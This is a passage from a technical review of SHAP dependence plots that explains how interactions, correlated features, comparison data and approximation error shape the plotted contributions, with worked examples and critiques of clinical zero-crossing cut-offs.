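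An analyst who only wants the final curve can get it with much less computation, because for marginal SHAP values a feature's main effect is its partial dependence minus the baseline. If this curve is added to the dependence plot as a reference line, each dot's vertical distance from it is the feature's total share of all its interactions in that row. n-Shapley values can then show which interactions make up this distance.

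To calculate them, Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so explaining one row with 1,000 comparison rows takes about a million predictions. A full explanation contains 1,023 numbers, compared with 55 for $n = 2$ and 10 for ordinary SHAP values. Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate precisely, as the seven-dimensional checkerboard showed.

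To make the result easier to read, Bordt and von Luxburg draw one stacked bar per feature and divide each interaction equally among the features involved. The segments of a bar add up to the feature's SHAP value, and each segment's colour shows how many features interact. For a random forest trained on the same income task, the bars included interactions of very high order. Such a chart can show that a model is far from additive, but not which features interact.

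Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, object that the number of terms grows exponentially, which makes the explanation hard to interpret. They propose grouping features that interact significantly and giving each group one value. The model $2a + 3ab + 4c$ would get two values, one for $a$ and $b$ together and one for $c$. This avoids splitting the interaction between $a$ and $b$, but the shared value also includes the main effect of $a$, so it does not help an analyst who wants to plot $a$ by itself.

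### Separate plots for separate regions

Another way to deal with an interaction is to divide the data so that it disappears within each part. If $b$ is always −1, then $2a + 3ab$ is just $-a$, and a plot of $a$ for those rows shows its true effect. The algorithm that Herbinger and colleagues used in their simulations, called GADGET, looks for such regions in five steps:

1. The analyst chooses the features to plot and the features on which the algorithm may split the data.
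2. The algorithm measures the effect of each plotted feature in each row, using ICE curves, SHAP values or local slopes.
3. At each value of a plotted feature, it adds up the squared distances between the rows' effects and their average. The sum over all values is the feature's heterogeneity.
4. It tries every permitted feature and cut-off, such as $b \le 0$, and keeps the split that leaves the least heterogeneity within the two resulting groups.
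5. It repeats this within each group until a further split would bring too little improvement or leave too few rows.

ICE curves can start at different heights even without interactions, so the algorithm first shifts each curve to average zero. It then produces a small decision tree, with a separate set of plots for each final region.

For $2a + 3ab$, the shifted ICE curves of $a$ are $5a$ in half of the rows and $-a$ in the other half. At $a = 1$, they equal 5 and −1, each 3 away from the average of 2. Splitting on $b$ groups identical curves together, so the heterogeneity falls to zero. One regional curve then rises by 10 and the other falls by 2, which are the true effects.

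In Herbinger and colleagues' simulation with slopes of 3 and −3, the single split on $X_3$ removed about 98 percent of the heterogeneity in the ICE curves for $X_1$. The algorithm selected $X_3$ from all three candidate features without being told which one interacts with $X_1$. The example is easy, however, because a single cut-off can separate the two slopes completely.

A gradual interaction is harder to divide into regions. If $b$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope of $a$ in $3ab$ takes every value from −3 to 3. A split at $b = 0$ leaves slopes from −3 to 0 in one region and from 0 to 3 in the other, which removes 75 percent of the heterogeneity. Four equal regions remove 94 percent and eight remove 98 percent, but eight regions require eight plots, and the regions' boundaries do not correspond to any threshold in the model.

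### Recomputing SHAP values within regions

Sorting the existing SHAP values into regions does not show the true effects, because these values still include the average effect over all rows. If the analyst recalculates them using only comparison rows with $b = -1$, $b$ no longer varies and the SHAP value of $a$ becomes $-a$. The dots then fall by 2, as the prediction does. Recalculation also changes the baseline to the region's own average, so heights in different regions are not directly comparable.

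Recalculating the SHAP values after each split also helps the algorithm find further splits. In the simulation with five different slopes, the correct number of regions was five. For both the XGBoost model and a random forest, the median number of regions found was five with recalculation and two without. Recalculation takes more computing time because the software has to explain the rows again after every split.

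Strong correlation between features can make the algorithm split on the wrong one. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the simulation with the sign-changing slope 30 times at each of several levels of correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$. With correlations up to 0.7, the algorithm always split on $X_3$ first. At 0.9, with a neural network, it chose the wrong feature in 30 percent of runs when it used ICE curves and in 3 percent when it used SHAP values.

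It made no such errors with accumulated local effects (ALE), which measure how the prediction changes when a feature moves slightly from its actual value. ICE curves and marginal SHAP values also use predictions for combinations of $X_1$ and $X_3$ that rarely occur in the data, where the network's output is unreliable.

### A permutation test for interactions

With many features, GADGET may split on one that doesn't interact with any other. Herbinger and colleagues therefore suggest selecting the interacting features first, with a procedure called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection). PINT shuffles the outcomes among the rows, which breaks every link between the features and the outcome but keeps the correlations among the features. It then retrains the model and measures each feature's heterogeneity, which can now come only from noise or correlation. After, say, 100 repetitions,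 PINT selects the features whose heterogeneity in the original model exceeds the 95th percentile of the values from the shuffled data.

One test of PINT used simulated data with the outcome $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_3$ was a slightly noisy copy of $x_2$. A fourth feature had no effect. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, but a model could easily learn an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ instead. In 30 repetitions with 300 rows and 30 with 500, PINT nearly always selected $x_1$ and $x_2$, and never selected $x_3$ or the fourth feature. Without PINT, GADGET also split on $x_3$, and sometimes on the fourth feature.

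The H-statistic, an older measure of interaction strength, was less useful here. Even the irrelevant feature scored above zero, and there is no accepted cut-off for deciding which scores matter.

Herbinger and colleagues do not consider PINT a formal statistical test. PINT shuffles the outcomes, which removes the main effects as well as the interactions, but a real model without interactions can still have strong main effects. The error rate stays at the chosen 5 percent only if the training method is no more likely to learn false interactions from the real data than from the shuffled data. The researchers expect this to hold in most cases, but it can fail when features are strongly dependent and the false interaction is easier to learn than the true effect. PINT also requires retraining the model 100 times, which may be impractical for large models.

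### Drawing the shape of an interaction

Regions show that an effect differs between groups, but not how it changes as the second feature increases. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) draws this relationship as a curve. It uses local slopes from ALE instead of SHAP values, so it can explain the spread in a dependence plot but does not split the plotted dots.

SAILS divides the range of the plotted feature into intervals. For each row, it calculates the predictions at the lower and upper ends of the row's interval, with the other features unchanged, and divides the difference by the interval's width to get the local slope. Within an interval, the plotted feature is almost constant, so any variation in slope must come from interactions. SAILS then fits an additive model to the slopes in each interval, with one curve for each of the other features.

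If $a$ and $b$ are continuous, the slope of $2a + 3ab$ with respect to $a$ is $2 + 3b$. An additive model of that slope would have a constant of 2 and a straight line in $b$, $3b$. It recovers the full interaction, whereas a SHAP dependence plot shows half of it.

The curves also show what kind of interaction the model contains. For $3ab$, the curve for $b$ is the same in every interval of $a$, so one curve describes the whole interaction. For $3a^2b$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $6ab$, so the curves for $b$ are straight lines whose steepness depends on $a$. One curve and a scaling factor are enough to describe them. For $\sin(\pi ab)$, the curve's shape changes from one interval to the next, so SAILS must draw a separate curve for each.

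Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on known functions of nine features, three of which had no effect. With independent features and only two-way interactions, it found the interactions with very few false alarms and classified all of them correctly. Detection still worked when features were strongly correlated, but classification became less reliable. Interactions of three or more features distorted the curves because the additive models have no terms for them. Heiß and colleagues applied SAILS directly to the functions, so the results do not include errors that a trained model would add.

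The paper also applies SAILS to an XGBoost model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the plotted feature. All six other features interacted with it. The model predicted higher consumption when radiation and temperature were both low or both high. Heiß and colleagues suggest that people need light and heating in the first case and cooling in the second, which is plausible, though the curves describe only the model's predictions.

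In the detection scores for this example, even the weakest partner, wind speed, had an approximate p-value of $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$. Heiß and colleagues treat these p-values as a rough guide, because the slopes come straight from the model and do not contain the random errors that the test assumes. An interaction with a tiny p-value can still be small, so its size has to be read from the height of the curves.

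### Following one row through its interactions

FINCH, an interactive tool by Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), helps an analyst see how several features act together in a single prediction without looking at every possible combination. It starts with the average prediction at each value of one feature. The user then adds other features one at a time, and each time the tool draws a new curve using only rows that resemble the row being explained on all the added features.

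In a bike rental example, the curve for the hour of the day has two peaks, at the rush hours. The chosen row is from a winter weekend. When the user adds the day of the week, the tool keeps only weekend rows, and the curve has a single peak in the afternoon instead. Adding the season then shows how winter weekends differ from other weekends. Each step adds one feature, so the user can examine interactions among three or more features, which a dependence plot coloured by a single feature can hide.

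Kleinau and colleagues found an interaction between exercise, sex and high blood pressure in a model of diabetes risk. Predicted risk was lower among people who exercised, and the difference was greater for women than for men. But among people with high blood pressure, exercise was not associated with lower predicted risk for either sex.

FINCH uses only real rows, so it avoids unrealistic combinations of features. But the rows it keeps may also differ in features the user has not added, and those differences affect the curves. The tool keeps at least 50 rows, and at least 5 percent of the dataset, at every step, so if few rows closely match the chosen one, it includes less similar ones. It displays the selected rows' feature values so the user can check how similar they are.

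An optional dotted line separates main effects from interactions by showing where the previous curve would be if the new feature only shifted it up or down by a constant. The gap between this line and the new curve is the interaction. In the bike example, winter's main effect lowers the whole curve, and the interaction lowers it further in the morning but raises it slightly in the evening.

Kleinau and colleagues tested the tool with five machine-learning experts who knew SHAP well. The experts rated its usability at 82 out of 100 and quickly understood the curves for subsets of the data. All five struggled with the interaction display, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Five people are too few to estimate how common the difficulty is, and feeling that you understand a plot is weaker evidence than answering questions about it correctly. Still, analysts who show separated effects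 to less experienced readers will probably need to explain them, ideally with an example small enough to check by hand.

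## How correlated features and the choice of comparison data change the plot

Conditional SHAP values depend on correlations among the features as well as on interactions, so an additive model can produce a plot with vertical spread, and a feature the model never uses can have nonzero contributions.

### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are standard normal, with correlation $r$, and the baseline is 0. With marginal SHAP values, fixing $x_2$ never changes the average prediction, so $x_2$ contributes 0 and $x_1$ contributes its full value.

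With conditional values, $x_2$ matters because it carries information about $x_1$. If only $x_2$ is known, the average of $x_1$ is $rx_2$. Revealing $x_2$ first therefore changes the average prediction from 0 to $rx_2$. Revealing it second changes nothing, because the prediction is already $x_1$. The mean over the two orders gives

$$\phi_2 = \frac{r x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{r x_2}{2}.$$

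*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives this result from a general formula for linear models with two correlated features. Shapley's rule gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$, the average prediction when some features are known. The result does not break this rule, because $x_2$ does change $v$.

With a correlation of 0.8, the two versions give these contributions:

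| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Marginal, $x_1$ | Marginal, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

In the last row, the prediction is above the baseline, yet the only feature that the model uses has a negative contribution.

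The model ignores $x_2$, but the conditional dependence plot for $x_2$ is a thin line that rises with a slope of 0.4 and crosses zero in the middle, so its contributions are both positive and negative. The plot for $x_1$ is scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.24 among the contributions for rows with $x_1 = 1$, even though $x_1$ has no interactions. A reader would probably conclude from these plots that $x_2$ has a simple additive effect and that $x_1$ interacts with something. The spread in $x_1$'s contributions is widest at a correlation of about 0.7 and disappears at a correlation of 1, where the features are copies of each other and each receives half of the prediction.

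According to SHAP's reference page for the plot, vertical dispersion represents interaction effects. This is true for exact marginal values but not for conditional ones. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) draws the same contrast for normally distributed features. If the features are independent, a contribution depends only on the feature's own distance from its average, but if they are correlated, it also depends on the values of the other features.

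Colour can help to tell the two causes apart. Colouring the dots for $x_1$ by $x_2$ shows parallel bands with a slope of 1, whereas the bands in the fever tree have different slopes. Conditional values give parallel bands for any additive model of two features, but with more features, correlation can also tilt the bands. SHAP interaction values do not reliably separate the causes. When the software calculates them from conditional averages, the value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $-rx_2/2$, so the correlation appears as an interaction. A more reliable check is to recalculate the plot with marginal values, which removes the spread in this example.

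### Predictions for unrealistic combinations

Marginal values have a different weakness. To calculate them, the software combines the known features of one row with the remaining features of other rows. If the features are correlated, many of these combinations are unrealistic. In Rozenfeld's example, mixing ages and driving licences from different rows produces licensed drivers under 16. A model has no training data for such people, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

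A model's predictions for feature combinations that never occur can change the contributions of ordinary rows. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and are −1 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half. One model predicts $x_1$. A second model also predicts $x_1$ but adds 10 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, which never happens, so the models agree on every row. For a row with both features at 1, the first model's marginal contributions are +1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The second model's are +3.5 and −2.5, because the average prediction with only $x_1$ known includes the combination that never occurs. Conditional values are +0.5 for each feature in both models.

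Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that such extrapolation is especially misleading when a model relies on interactions. It does no harm in an additive model, because each term depends on one feature and the software only uses values of that feature that occur in the data. Molnar and colleagues also note that extrapolation can be the right choice for an analyst who wants to know how a model responds outside the usual range of the data.

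Herbinger and colleagues show the problem in a correlated version of their simulation, in which the slope of $X_1$ is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of $X_3$. They set $X_1$ equal to $X_3$ plus a little random noise and trained the same kind of neural network on 500 rows. The network explained 92 percent of the variation in new data, almost as much as without the correlation. It had no training rows that combined a low $X_1$ with a high $X_3$, or the reverse, but the ICE curves still extended through those regions. The accuracy on new data did not reveal this gap because the new rows had the same correlation.

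The marginal values in a SHAP dependence plot can depend on the same unreliable predictions, even though every dot represents an observed row. This is not visible in the histogram along the bottom of the plot, because the histogram shows only one feature at a time.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this extrapolation by changing a feature only slightly. Like SAILS, the method starts from the difference between each row's predictions at the two ends of its interval. It averages these differences within each interval, adds the averages up from left to right, and shifts the resulting curve so that its average is zero. For very narrow intervals, the curve before the shift is

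$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_j}\,\middle|\,X_j = z\right] dz,$$

where $z_0$ is the feature's lowest value.

For the model that outputs $x_1$, the ALE curve for $x_2$ is flat, showing no effect, because changing $x_2$ never changes the prediction. The curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with a slope of 1. ALE produces these curves without combining features from different rows.

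In Herbinger and colleagues' correlated simulation, the ALE curves did not extrapolate, but the overall curve can be misread. Rows with a low $X_1$ nearly all have a negative $X_3$ and a slope of −3, while rows with a high $X_1$ nearly all have a slope of 3. For a model that had learned the function perfectly, the ALE curve for $X_1$ would therefore be roughly V-shaped. This curve would describe the effect where the rows lie, but readers could not tell from it that the slope depends on $X_3$ and not on $X_1$ itself. An ALE curve also shows only averages, so it cannot replace the individual dots of a dependence plot.

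### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Rozenfeld argues for marginal values, building on a causal argument by Janzing and colleagues. A model's inputs are numbers that someone enters, and changing one does not change the others, even if the real quantities are closely related. Setting some inputs to fixed values while the rest vary as they do in the data gives exactly the marginal average.

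Rozenfeld then shows that, with two features, a conditional value is the average of the values given by two causal assumptions. In the ignored-feature example, $x_2$ receives 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and $rx_2$ if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Its conditional value is therefore $rx_2/2$, although the data may support neither assumption. Rozenfeld concludes that using conditional values confuses correlation with causation and that analysts should avoid them when features are correlated. On this view, the extrapolation behind marginal values is a practical problem that better models and more data can reduce.

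This is a strong objection to reading conditional values causally, but they also have a purely statistical meaning. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values and presents them as a measure of the information each feature's value carries. In the ignored-feature example, someone who knows only $x_2$ can predict the model's output better than someone who knows nothing.

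Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that the right version depends on who needs the explanation. They imagine one model, which outputs $x_1$, in two settings:

- In a court, $x_1$ is whether a convict has reoffended before and $x_2$ is race. The convict wants to know whether the model uses race, and the marginal value of zero shows that it does not.
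- In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. Michiels and colleagues want obesity to receive some of the heart-attack risk, because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

The court example is persuasive about direct use, but a model can still treat racial groups differently through a correlated feature, and a marginal value of zero for race would not reveal this. A conditional value isn't enough for the hospital example, because it would be the same if obesity and heart rate merely had a common cause. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships would be more intuitive, but note that analysts often don't know them.

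One proposal splits each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes through correlated features. For the feature the model ignores, the direct part is zero and all of $rx_2/2$ comes through the correlation. But for $x_1$, the direct part is still $x_1 - rx_2/2$, so its plot keeps the vertical spread.

Chen and colleagues note that marginal values are much simpler to estimate than conditional values, which require knowing how the unknown features are distributed for every set of known ones. But Michiels and colleagues point to research in which attackers exploited a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide bias from marginal explanations. The second of the two models that agree on every row shows why this is possible.

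*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a third variant the clearest. This variant draws every unknown feature independently, which produces even more unrealistic combinations than the marginal version does. An explanation that people find clear may therefore rely more on predictions that the data cannot support.

Marginal values are usually the better choice for a dependence plot meant to show how a model uses a feature, because spread then has only one cause apart from estimation error. Conditional values suit an analyst who wants to know which features are informative about the prediction. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report which kind they used. A reader cannot interpret the spread without knowing this.

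### Tree SHAP's path-dependent option

The original Tree SHAP algorithm, now called path-dependent, needs no separate comparison data. It passes a row down each tree, following the row's own branch at splits on known features. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way.

Lundberg and colleagues presented the result as a conditional average, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives a counterexample. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) attributes the difference to an assumption that the probabilities can be factored along the tree's path. This assumption ignores the information that a known feature further down the tree provides about an unknown one higher up.

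The fever tree shows the consequences if the symptoms are correlated. Suppose that, of 2,500 patients, 1,500 have both symptoms, 250 have only a fever, 250 have only a cough and 500 have neither. These are the proportions that *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) uses to prove that two trees with identical predictions can have different path-dependent values. The score is still 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so the baseline is 48. For a patient with both symptoms, the calculations are:

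| Method | Average if only fever is known | Average if only cough is known | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 56 | 56 | +16 | +16 |
| Conditional | 68.6 | 68.6 | +16 | +16 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on fever first | 68.6 | 56 | +22.3 | +9.7 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on cough first | 56 | 68.6 | +9.7 | +22.3 |

The path-dependent method uses the conditional average for one symptom and the marginal average for the other, and the order of the splits determines which is which. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that marginal and conditional values are not affected by the order of the splits, because they depend only on a model's predictions and the data.

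Path-dependent values can also create spread without an interaction. Suppose a tree gives 10 points for each symptom and splits on fever first. With the same patients, a cough contributes +2.2 if the patient also has a fever and +4.8 if not. Its marginal value is +3 in both cases.

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of Tree SHAP use marginal values by default, but older plots may well show path-dependent values. The blood pressure plot comes from the same 2018 paper as the original algorithm, so some of its spread may be due to the correlation between blood pressure and age.

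### How comparison data move the zero line

The choice of comparison data matters even if no features are correlated. For the model that predicts $2x$, if $x$ averages 5 in the comparison data, the contribution at $x = 6$ is $2(6-5) = +2$. If $x$ averages 8 instead, the contribution is $2(6-8) = -4$. The model and its prediction of 12 are the same, but the baseline has risen from 10 to 16. Every dot moves down by 6, and the line crosses zero at 8 instead of 5.

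In an additive model, changing the comparison data shifts each feature's dots up or down without changing the shape of the plot. If the model has interactions, the slopes can also change, as they did for $2a + 3ab$ when $b = 1$ became more common.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested how comparison data affects the SHAP values of a neural network that predicts deaths in hospital. Their data covered 44,918 intensive-care patients, 8.8 percent of whom died. They calculated SHAP values with comparison data that had the same death rate, and again with data in which half the patients had died. The feature ranking changed somewhat, although the most and least important features stayed much the same. In the beeswarm plots, 11 of the 14 dots that had seemed out of line with the general trend no longer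 did.

Liu and colleagues recommend such balanced data because they expect ordinary comparison data to overstate the contributions for patients who die. But a contribution has no correct size independent of its baseline. Ordinary data represent the hospital's actual patients, while balanced data represent an artificial population with a much higher death rate. Either comparison can be useful, but balanced data make many patients look healthier than they would beside the hospital's actual patients. Seeing fewer odd-looking dots is also weak evidence of accuracy, because Liu and colleagues identified the dots by eye and had no correct values to check them against.

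### Zero crossings as clinical cut-offs

Some medical researchers use the point where a dependence plot crosses zero as a cut-off between low and high risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Interpretable Machine Learning Prognostic Model Integrating Inflammatory-Nutritional Biomarkers for Post-Prostatectomy Biochemical Recurrence*, which studied 320 men who had surgery for prostate cancer. The cancer marker PSA rose again in 125 of them. The researchers drew smooth curves through the SHAP values of four blood and tumour measures and took the zero crossings as "clinical cutoffs". The cut-off for the ratio of lymphocytes to monocytes, two types of white blood cell, was 3.9.

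All four cut-offs divided the men into groups with different recurrence rates (p < 0.0001). Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the cut-offs less likely to be mathematical artefacts. However, if risk falls steadily as the ratio rises, a cut-off of 3 or 5 could also separate the men into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. The comparison therefore shows that the ratio is related to recurrence, but it doesn't show that anything changes at 3.9. The men also came from the same hospital cohort that the researchers had used to build the model.

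Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found worse outcomes below a ratio of 3.75. That figure is similar to their own cut-off, which could reflect a real threshold or similar typical values in the two groups of patients. A hospital with sicker patients could get a different cut-off from the same prostate model, just as the zero crossing of the $2x$ model moves with the comparison data. Wang and colleagues call their cut-offs exploratory and say the model needs external validation before it can guide clinical decisions.

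In *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define risk thresholds as the points where SHAP values are zero, and interpret them as values beyond which a feature has a different or stronger effect. But the effect need not change at zero, since a straight line has the same slope on both sides. They also added synthetic cases of liver injury to their training data because only 5 percent of the patients had developed it. If the comparison data came from this rebalanced set, the SHAP values would be measured relative to a population with far more liver injury than the real one.

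A patient at the point where a feature's SHAP value crosses zero still has the baseline risk, plus or minus the contributions of all other features. *Evaluating non-linear thresholds and synergistic interactions in the comorbidity of preoperative insomnia* wrongly describes this crossing for the stress hormone cortisol, at about 400 nmol/L, as "the point of zero risk".

Interactions can also make a smooth curve cross zero where many individual dots lie above or below it. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients* reports a crossing at age 78 for deaths from sepsis with kidney injury, but warns that age may still contribute negatively for a particular 85-year-old. *Development, internal testing, and external validation of an interpretable machine-learning model*, on blood clots after surgery, warns that crossings depend on the model and the sample and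 are not validated cut-offs or treatment targets.

Even a cut-off chosen by a different rule can be very uncertain. Redlich, Pfaehler and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Survival Prediction in Pediatric Adrenocortical Tumors*, used SHAP values to look for the tumour volume that best separated high-risk from low-risk children. They refitted the model on 500 random resamples of their 97 patients. The estimated cut-off was 190 mL, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 127 to 910 mL, a range that a single plot would not have shown.

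### Approximation errors near zero

Small errors move the zero crossing most where the curve is shallow. If an error shifts the whole curve by $\delta$, the crossing moves by roughly $\delta$ divided by the slope. A shift of 0.05 moves the crossing by 0.025 units if the slope is 2, but by 1 unit if the slope is 0.05.

Using a limited number of comparison rows shifts all the dots up or down together, and those near zero can change sign. In the $2x$ model where $x$ is equally often 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the baseline from 100 randomly chosen rows has a standard error of about 0.28. Methods that sample subsets of features add a separate error to each dot. If a contribution is really +0.02 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate would be negative in about a third of runs. For a contribution of +0.2, the estimate would almost never be negative.

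Some approximations get signs wrong for other reasons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, on a network that counted pixels of certain colours and identified the most common colour. They had set the network's weights by hand, so they knew which pixels raised or lowered the score for each colour. Deep SHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed the test when the researchers ignored signs but failed when they considered positive or negative contributions separately.

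The test used images and artificial networks, so it does not show how often Deep SHAP is wrong on tables of patient data. But Liu and colleagues used the same approximation, and some of their odd-looking dots may have been such errors. Kernel SHAP did much better in Bordt and von Luxburg's test on an additive model.

Software often doesn't show how large such errors are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two packages for conditional values, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide confidence intervals proven to be reliable, even for a feature's overall importance. Repeating the calculation with different comparison rows and random seeds shows which signs are too uncertain to interpret. Repetition cannot detect an error that is the same in every run, as Deep SHAP's may be, so for a neural network, a few rows are worth checking with a slower, more exact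 method.

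## What the plot does and does not say about changing a feature

When SHAP values rise with blood pressure, a doctor cannot conclude from the plot alone that the model would predict a higher risk for a patient if someone entered a higher blood pressure, or that the patient would be safer with a lower one. Anyone with access to the model can check the first claim by changing the input and reading the new prediction. The second depends on causes in the world, which the model may not have learned.

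### What one contribution reveals about direction

Bilodeau and colleagues examine whether one row's contributions can be used to tell if the prediction would rise or fall when a feature changes, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and linear if the contributions for a sum of models are the sums of those for each model. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the row, has both properties.

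The theorems also require a rich enough class of possible models. Roughly, the class must include models that give a row the same contributions but respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a straight model simply predicts $x$. A zigzag model makes the same predictions except between 6 and 8, where it rises steeply, falls and rises again:

| $x$ | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
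|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight model | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Zigzag model | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Both models average 5 over the data and predict 7 at $x = 7$, so $x$ contributes +2 in both. Raising $x$ from 7 to 7.5 raises the straight model's prediction by 0.5 and lowers the zigzag model's by 1. Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces like these, so they easily meet the richness condition. Linear models do not meet it, because if $x$ averages 5 and contributes +2 at $x = 7$, the coefficient must be 1.

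Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a hypothesis test. A rule looks at the row's contributions and answers "rises" or "falls". Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "rises", in the worst case over all models whose prediction does rise. Its specificity is the same for "falls". The straight and zigzag models give the rule identical numbers, so it answers "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right with probability $p$ for the straight model and $1-p$ for the zigzag model, so

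$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le p + (1-p) = 1.$$

Flipping a coin also gives a sum of 1. However sophisticated the rule, it cannot beat guessing in the worst case.

Real models may rarely zigzag so sharply, so this does not imply that SHAP performs at chance on every model. But even for a simple polynomial, the sign of a contribution can often differ from the direction in which the model's output moves as the feature increases. For $x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the two differ half of the time.

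### What a whole plot adds

A dependence plot shows many contributions, so it can distinguish models that a single contribution cannot. If the data include rows throughout the range from 6.5 to 7.5, the dots there rise for the straight model and fall for the zigzag model. But if the data contain only whole numbers, the two plots are identical.

Enouen and Liu respond to the impossibility results by considering a curve instead of a single value. They define the SHAP trace of a row as its SHAP values across all values of one feature, with the row's other features held fixed. They prove that the trace is enough to settle any hypothesis about a model if and only if the models under consideration have no interactions.

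The dots in a dependence plot are not a trace, because they belong to different people. In an additive model this makes no difference, since a feature's contribution depends on that feature alone. In a model with interactions, changing one feature also changes the contributions of others. If $x'$ is the row after the change, completeness gives

$$f(x') - f(x) = \sum_j \bigl[\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)\bigr].$$

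The plot for a feature shows only that feature's term in this sum. In the model $2a + 3ab$ with $b = -1$, raising $a$ from −1 to 1 raises the contribution of $a$ by 1 but lowers the contribution of $b$ by 3, so the prediction falls by 2.

Günther and colleagues give the same explanation for their heart-disease plot, which rises with age although the patient's predicted risk falls. Among similar patients with chest pain during exercise, the contribution of that symptom varies from 0.3 to 0.5, so it must depend on other features, possibly including age. Changing age could shift this contribution and others, and the plot for age would not show those shifts.

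One proposed addition to the plot checks whether it describes how the prediction responds to a change in age. The software takes the 50 rows most similar to the patient and defines a region that contains them. It changes the age of every row in the region, records how each prediction changes, and draws dotted lines at the largest and smallest changes. If the lines stay close together, the plot approximately describes the response to age in that region. If they are far apart, the plot is unsuitable for this purpose.

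For $2a + 3ab$, raising $a$ from −1 to 1 changes the prediction by +10 when $b = 1$ and by −2 when $b = -1$. The dotted lines would lie on opposite sides of zero, so the direction of the change is uncertain. For $2a + ab$, the changes are +6 and +2. A reader could then trust that the prediction rises for every row, but no single number would give the size of the rise.

The lines apply only to the chosen region. A smaller region usually brings them closer together, but the conclusion then covers fewer patients. The check also relies on predictions for altered rows, and those rows may be unrealistic when features are correlated.

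Enouen and Liu suggest a simpler check for a whole dataset by training an additive model on it. If the additive model matches the original model's accuracy, or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. They found a large gap in accuracy in classifying bird photographs, but note that additive models often do well on tabular data.

Reproducing the predictions is the better test, because two equally accurate models can use features differently. But it can still mislead if the plot shows conditional SHAP values. The model from the previous section that outputs $x_1$ and ignores a correlated $x_2$ is additive, so it passes, yet its conditional plot for $x_2$ slopes upward. Such cases are consistent with Enouen and Liu's proof that, when features are correlated, some additive functions lie outside the class for which conditional SHAP values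 can settle every hypothesis.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. They find that this can work better than many complex attribution methods.

Checking the effect of a single change to a feature may need only one more prediction. In the fever tree, fever contributes +10 for the patient who has only a fever. But the model predicts a score of 0 both for this patient and for one with neither symptom, so removing the fever would not change the score. An ICE curve repeats this check over a range of values, so 100 values of one feature take 100 predictions.

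A counterfactual explanation searches for a similar row that receives a different decision. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account whose loan application is rejected. The bank advises her to raise the balance to 14,000 dollars. If she saves 5,000 dollars a year, she will be 34 when she applies again, and the model may reject her even if it would accept a 32-year-old with the same balance.

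They therefore want banks to state when such advice holds. In an example based on German credit data, the advice to the applicant is to save 100 marks. It holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she does not open a checking account, but a change of job could invalidate it.

### Counterfactual SHAP

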